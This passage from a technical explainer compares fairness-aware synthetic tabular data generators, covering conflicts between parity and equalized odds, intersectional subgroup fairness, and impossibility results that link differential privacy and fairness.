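If both rates are five points higher for women, the last two terms add up to −0.05. The gap of 0.103 in the first example then falls to 0.053, just above the 0.05 limit used in the CFGAN and FairGAN+ experiments. The classifier would be about 84% accurate, so the two notions can nearly hold together at a useful accuracy. It would violate predictive parity, however, because its predictions of high income would be right for 79% of men and 40% of women.

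### Generators scored on several measures

None of the GANs or VAEs described so far is trained for both parity and equalized odds. FairGAN+ and CFGAN used a separate model for each criterion and didn't test that model on the other criteria. In CFGAN's comparison, however, FairGAN, which was trained only for parity, also left only small causal effects, but with a large loss of fidelity.

FairFinGAN comes in two versions as well, but Le Quy and colleagues scored both on seven fairness measures. Their results for logistic regression on the Dutch census, with sex as the protected attribute, show the conflict more clearly than their results on Adult:

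| | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | PPV gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.327 | 0.299 | 0.019 | 81.6% |
| FairFinGAN, parity | 0.120 | 0.230 | 0.120 | 75.7% |
| FairFinGAN, equalized odds | 0.248 | 0.138 | 0.047 | 84.2% |

Each version did best on its own criterion. The parity version made the PPV gap six times larger, and the equalized-odds version left three-quarters of the parity gap in place. Both synthetic tables still had a gap of about 0.29 in recorded outcomes, so the arithmetic applies even if Le Quy and colleagues tested on synthetic rows, as seems likely. At the equalized-odds version's accuracy, perfectly equal error rates would still leave a parity gap of about 0.20.

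A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar rows, illustrates the exception for useless classifiers. Trained on the parity version's table, it had a parity gap of 0.002 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.018, but its accuracy was only 49% on an almost evenly split outcome. Its PPV gap was 0.286, nearly the same as the difference in base rates, as expected from random guesses.

The same effect may make FairDiffuseVQVAE look fairer than it is. Nagesh and colleagues scored it on both parity and equalized odds, but its classifiers had a much lower mean AUROC than those trained on the output of Yang and colleagues' diffusion model. Nagesh and colleagues also tried adding fairness penalties during training, including one based on the MMD, but dropped them because they reduced quality and barely improved fairness.

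### Sex and race together

Constraints can also conflict, or leave gaps, when there are several protected attributes. Suppose a table of 1,000 people has a rate of high income of exactly 25% among men, women, white people and everyone else. The numbers are invented:

| | People | High earners | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 600 | 138 | 23% |
| White women | 260 | 77 | 30% |
| Other men | 80 | 32 | 40% |
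| Other women | 60 | 3 | 5% |

If a generator had one penalty for the gap between the sexes and another for the gap between the races, both penalties would be zero here, although women who aren't white are at 5%. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side. In their example, a classifier accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but rejects every Black woman.

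They found similar but less extreme violations when applying standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that reweighting, adversarial debiasing and adjusting a trained classifier's decisions all often satisfy a constraint on each attribute but violate it for combinations of attributes.

Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes difficult, since ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning algorithms often manage it in practice. Their training method is a game in which a Learner proposes classifiers and an Auditor looks for the subgroup that each one treats worst. On a table of American communities with 18 protected attributes, it learned classifiers with nontrivial accuracy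 and roughly equal false positive rates across a large family of subgroups.

Tiwald and colleagues added a parity penalty to an existing synthetic data generator and applied it to four groups in the Adult dataset defined by sex and race together, rather than to each attribute separately. The rates of high income became much more similar across the four groups but not equal, and the researchers say a higher fairness weight would narrow the remaining differences. They tested classifiers only for the version that protects sex, so the experiment doesn't show whether predictions would also become more similar across the four groups.

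Their single-attribute version raised the ratio of women's to men's rates of high income from about 0.33 to 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule. They also tested it with an artificial proxy, a column equal to 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. In the synthetic table, the proxy remained linked to sex but lost most of its link to income. This was an easy test because the proxy was linked to income only through sex, so removing the link between sex and income also removes the proxy's. Marital status is harder to handle because it also predicts income among people of the same sex.

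Adding protected attributes also makes it harder to satisfy several fairness notions at once. Bell and colleagues prove that the largest difference in base rates between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, is at least as large as the difference for sex or race alone. Larger differences leave fewer classifiers that satisfy all the notions. Small groups, such as Adult's high-earning women who aren't white, also give a model few rows to learn from.

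### Privacy as a further constraint

A publisher may also need to protect the privacy of the people in the original table. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data* (Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) introduces PF-WGAN to combine privacy with fairness. This Wasserstein GAN adds two terms to the generator's loss, one for privacy and one for the signed parity gap, as in TabFairGAN. Both terms start after a few epochs of ordinary training, because adding them from the beginning produced unrealistic rows.

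They measure privacy by identifiability, the share of real rows that are closer to some synthetic row than to any other real row. One version of PF-WGAN measures the distance between each synthetic row and a paired real row, and the other uses the nearest real row. ADS-GAN is an earlier model that protects privacy only. Each cell gives the reported parity gap in the data, then identifiability, and the last column is the F1 score of a decision tree trained on the table and tested on real rows:

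| | Adult | COMPAS | Bank | Law School | Adult, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.07 / – | 0.26 / – | 0.026 / – | 0.042 / – | 0.617 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.10 / 21.7% | 0.26 / 2.4% | 0.02 / 25.8% | 0.05 / 17.3% | 0.503 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.10 / 25.1% | 0.18 / 2.6% | 0.026 / 30.4% | 0.005 / 15.7% | 0.512 |
| ADS-GAN | 0.96 / 0.01% | 0.20 / 0.01% | 0.12 / 0.02% | 0.10 / 0.07% | 0.355 |
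| PF-WGAN, paired | 0.08 / 17.8% | 0.21 / 2.5% | 0.02 / 24.6% | 0.05 / 15.0% | 0.435 |
| PF-WGAN, nearest | 0.11 / 20.1% | 0.23 / 2.5% | 0.00 / 25.3% | 0.03 / 13.0% | 0.473 |

PF-WGAN's gains are small, although Sarmin and colleagues conclude that it balances privacy, fairness and utility. Compared with the ordinary Wasserstein GAN, it lowered identifiability by a few points at most on three tables and raised it slightly on COMPAS. On Adult, neither version had a smaller fairness gap than the real data, and a decision tree trained on the paired version's rows was 71.5% accurate, worse than always predicting "low".

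The fairness figures are also doubtful. Sarmin and colleagues used the same columns and rows as TabFairGAN, but only their COMPAS figure matches that paper's. TabFairGAN reports gaps of 0.195 in Adult, 0.126 in Bank and 0.302 in Law School. Sarmin and colleagues measured fairness only in the generated table, so the experiment doesn't show whether classifiers trained on it are fair.

As printed, the privacy term adds the distance between real and generated rows to a loss that the generator minimises, which would pull the two closer together and weaken privacy. The code may use the opposite sign, since identifiability fell on most tables.

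Identifiability is a measurement and doesn't guarantee anything. Differential privacy does. It requires that changing one person's record hardly alters what an algorithm is likely to produce. For any two neighbouring databases D and D′ and any set S of outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection, and the strict form, δ = 0, is called pure differential privacy. A classifier trained only on the output of a differentially private generator has the same guarantee, because later processing can't undo it.

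Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that privacy and fairness can conflict even when the algorithm knows the whole population. According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), they proved that no classifier that satisfies both pure differential privacy and exact equal opportunity can be more accurate than one that always gives the same answer.

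Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof. It relies on a classifier having unequal true positive rates on a specially built population, but both rates there are actually 1. Agarwal then proved a stronger theorem, which also covers approximate fairness and notions such as demographic parity, in three steps:

1. Under pure differential privacy, a classifier that the algorithm might produce from one database must also be possible from a neighbouring one. If its probability there were zero, the inequality would force it to be zero in the first database too. A chain of neighbours connects any two databases, so every classifier the algorithm can produce is possible from every database.
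2. If the algorithm always produces a fair classifier, each of those classifiers must therefore be fair for every possible population.
3. Only a constant classifier is. Any other one rejects some person in one group and accepts some person in the other. A population made up mostly of people like the first, nearly all of them deserving, and people like the second, nearly all undeserving, makes it unfair.

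These conditions are stricter than most publishers need. The algorithm must never produce an unfair classifier, whatever the population, and δ must be exactly zero. Cummings and colleagues also show that a private algorithm can, with high probability, learn an approximately fair classifier. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* cites two algorithms that achieve equalized odds with a positive δ. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) describes several drawbacks of the impossibility results and instead studies how the trade-off depends on the size and frequency of subpopulations.

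The theorem therefore rules out a fair generator that always guarantees both properties, but it does not rule out a guarantee that has a small chance of failing. Small groups are likely to be the harder problem in practice, since Andrey and colleagues found that privacy noise distorts the rows of small groups the most.
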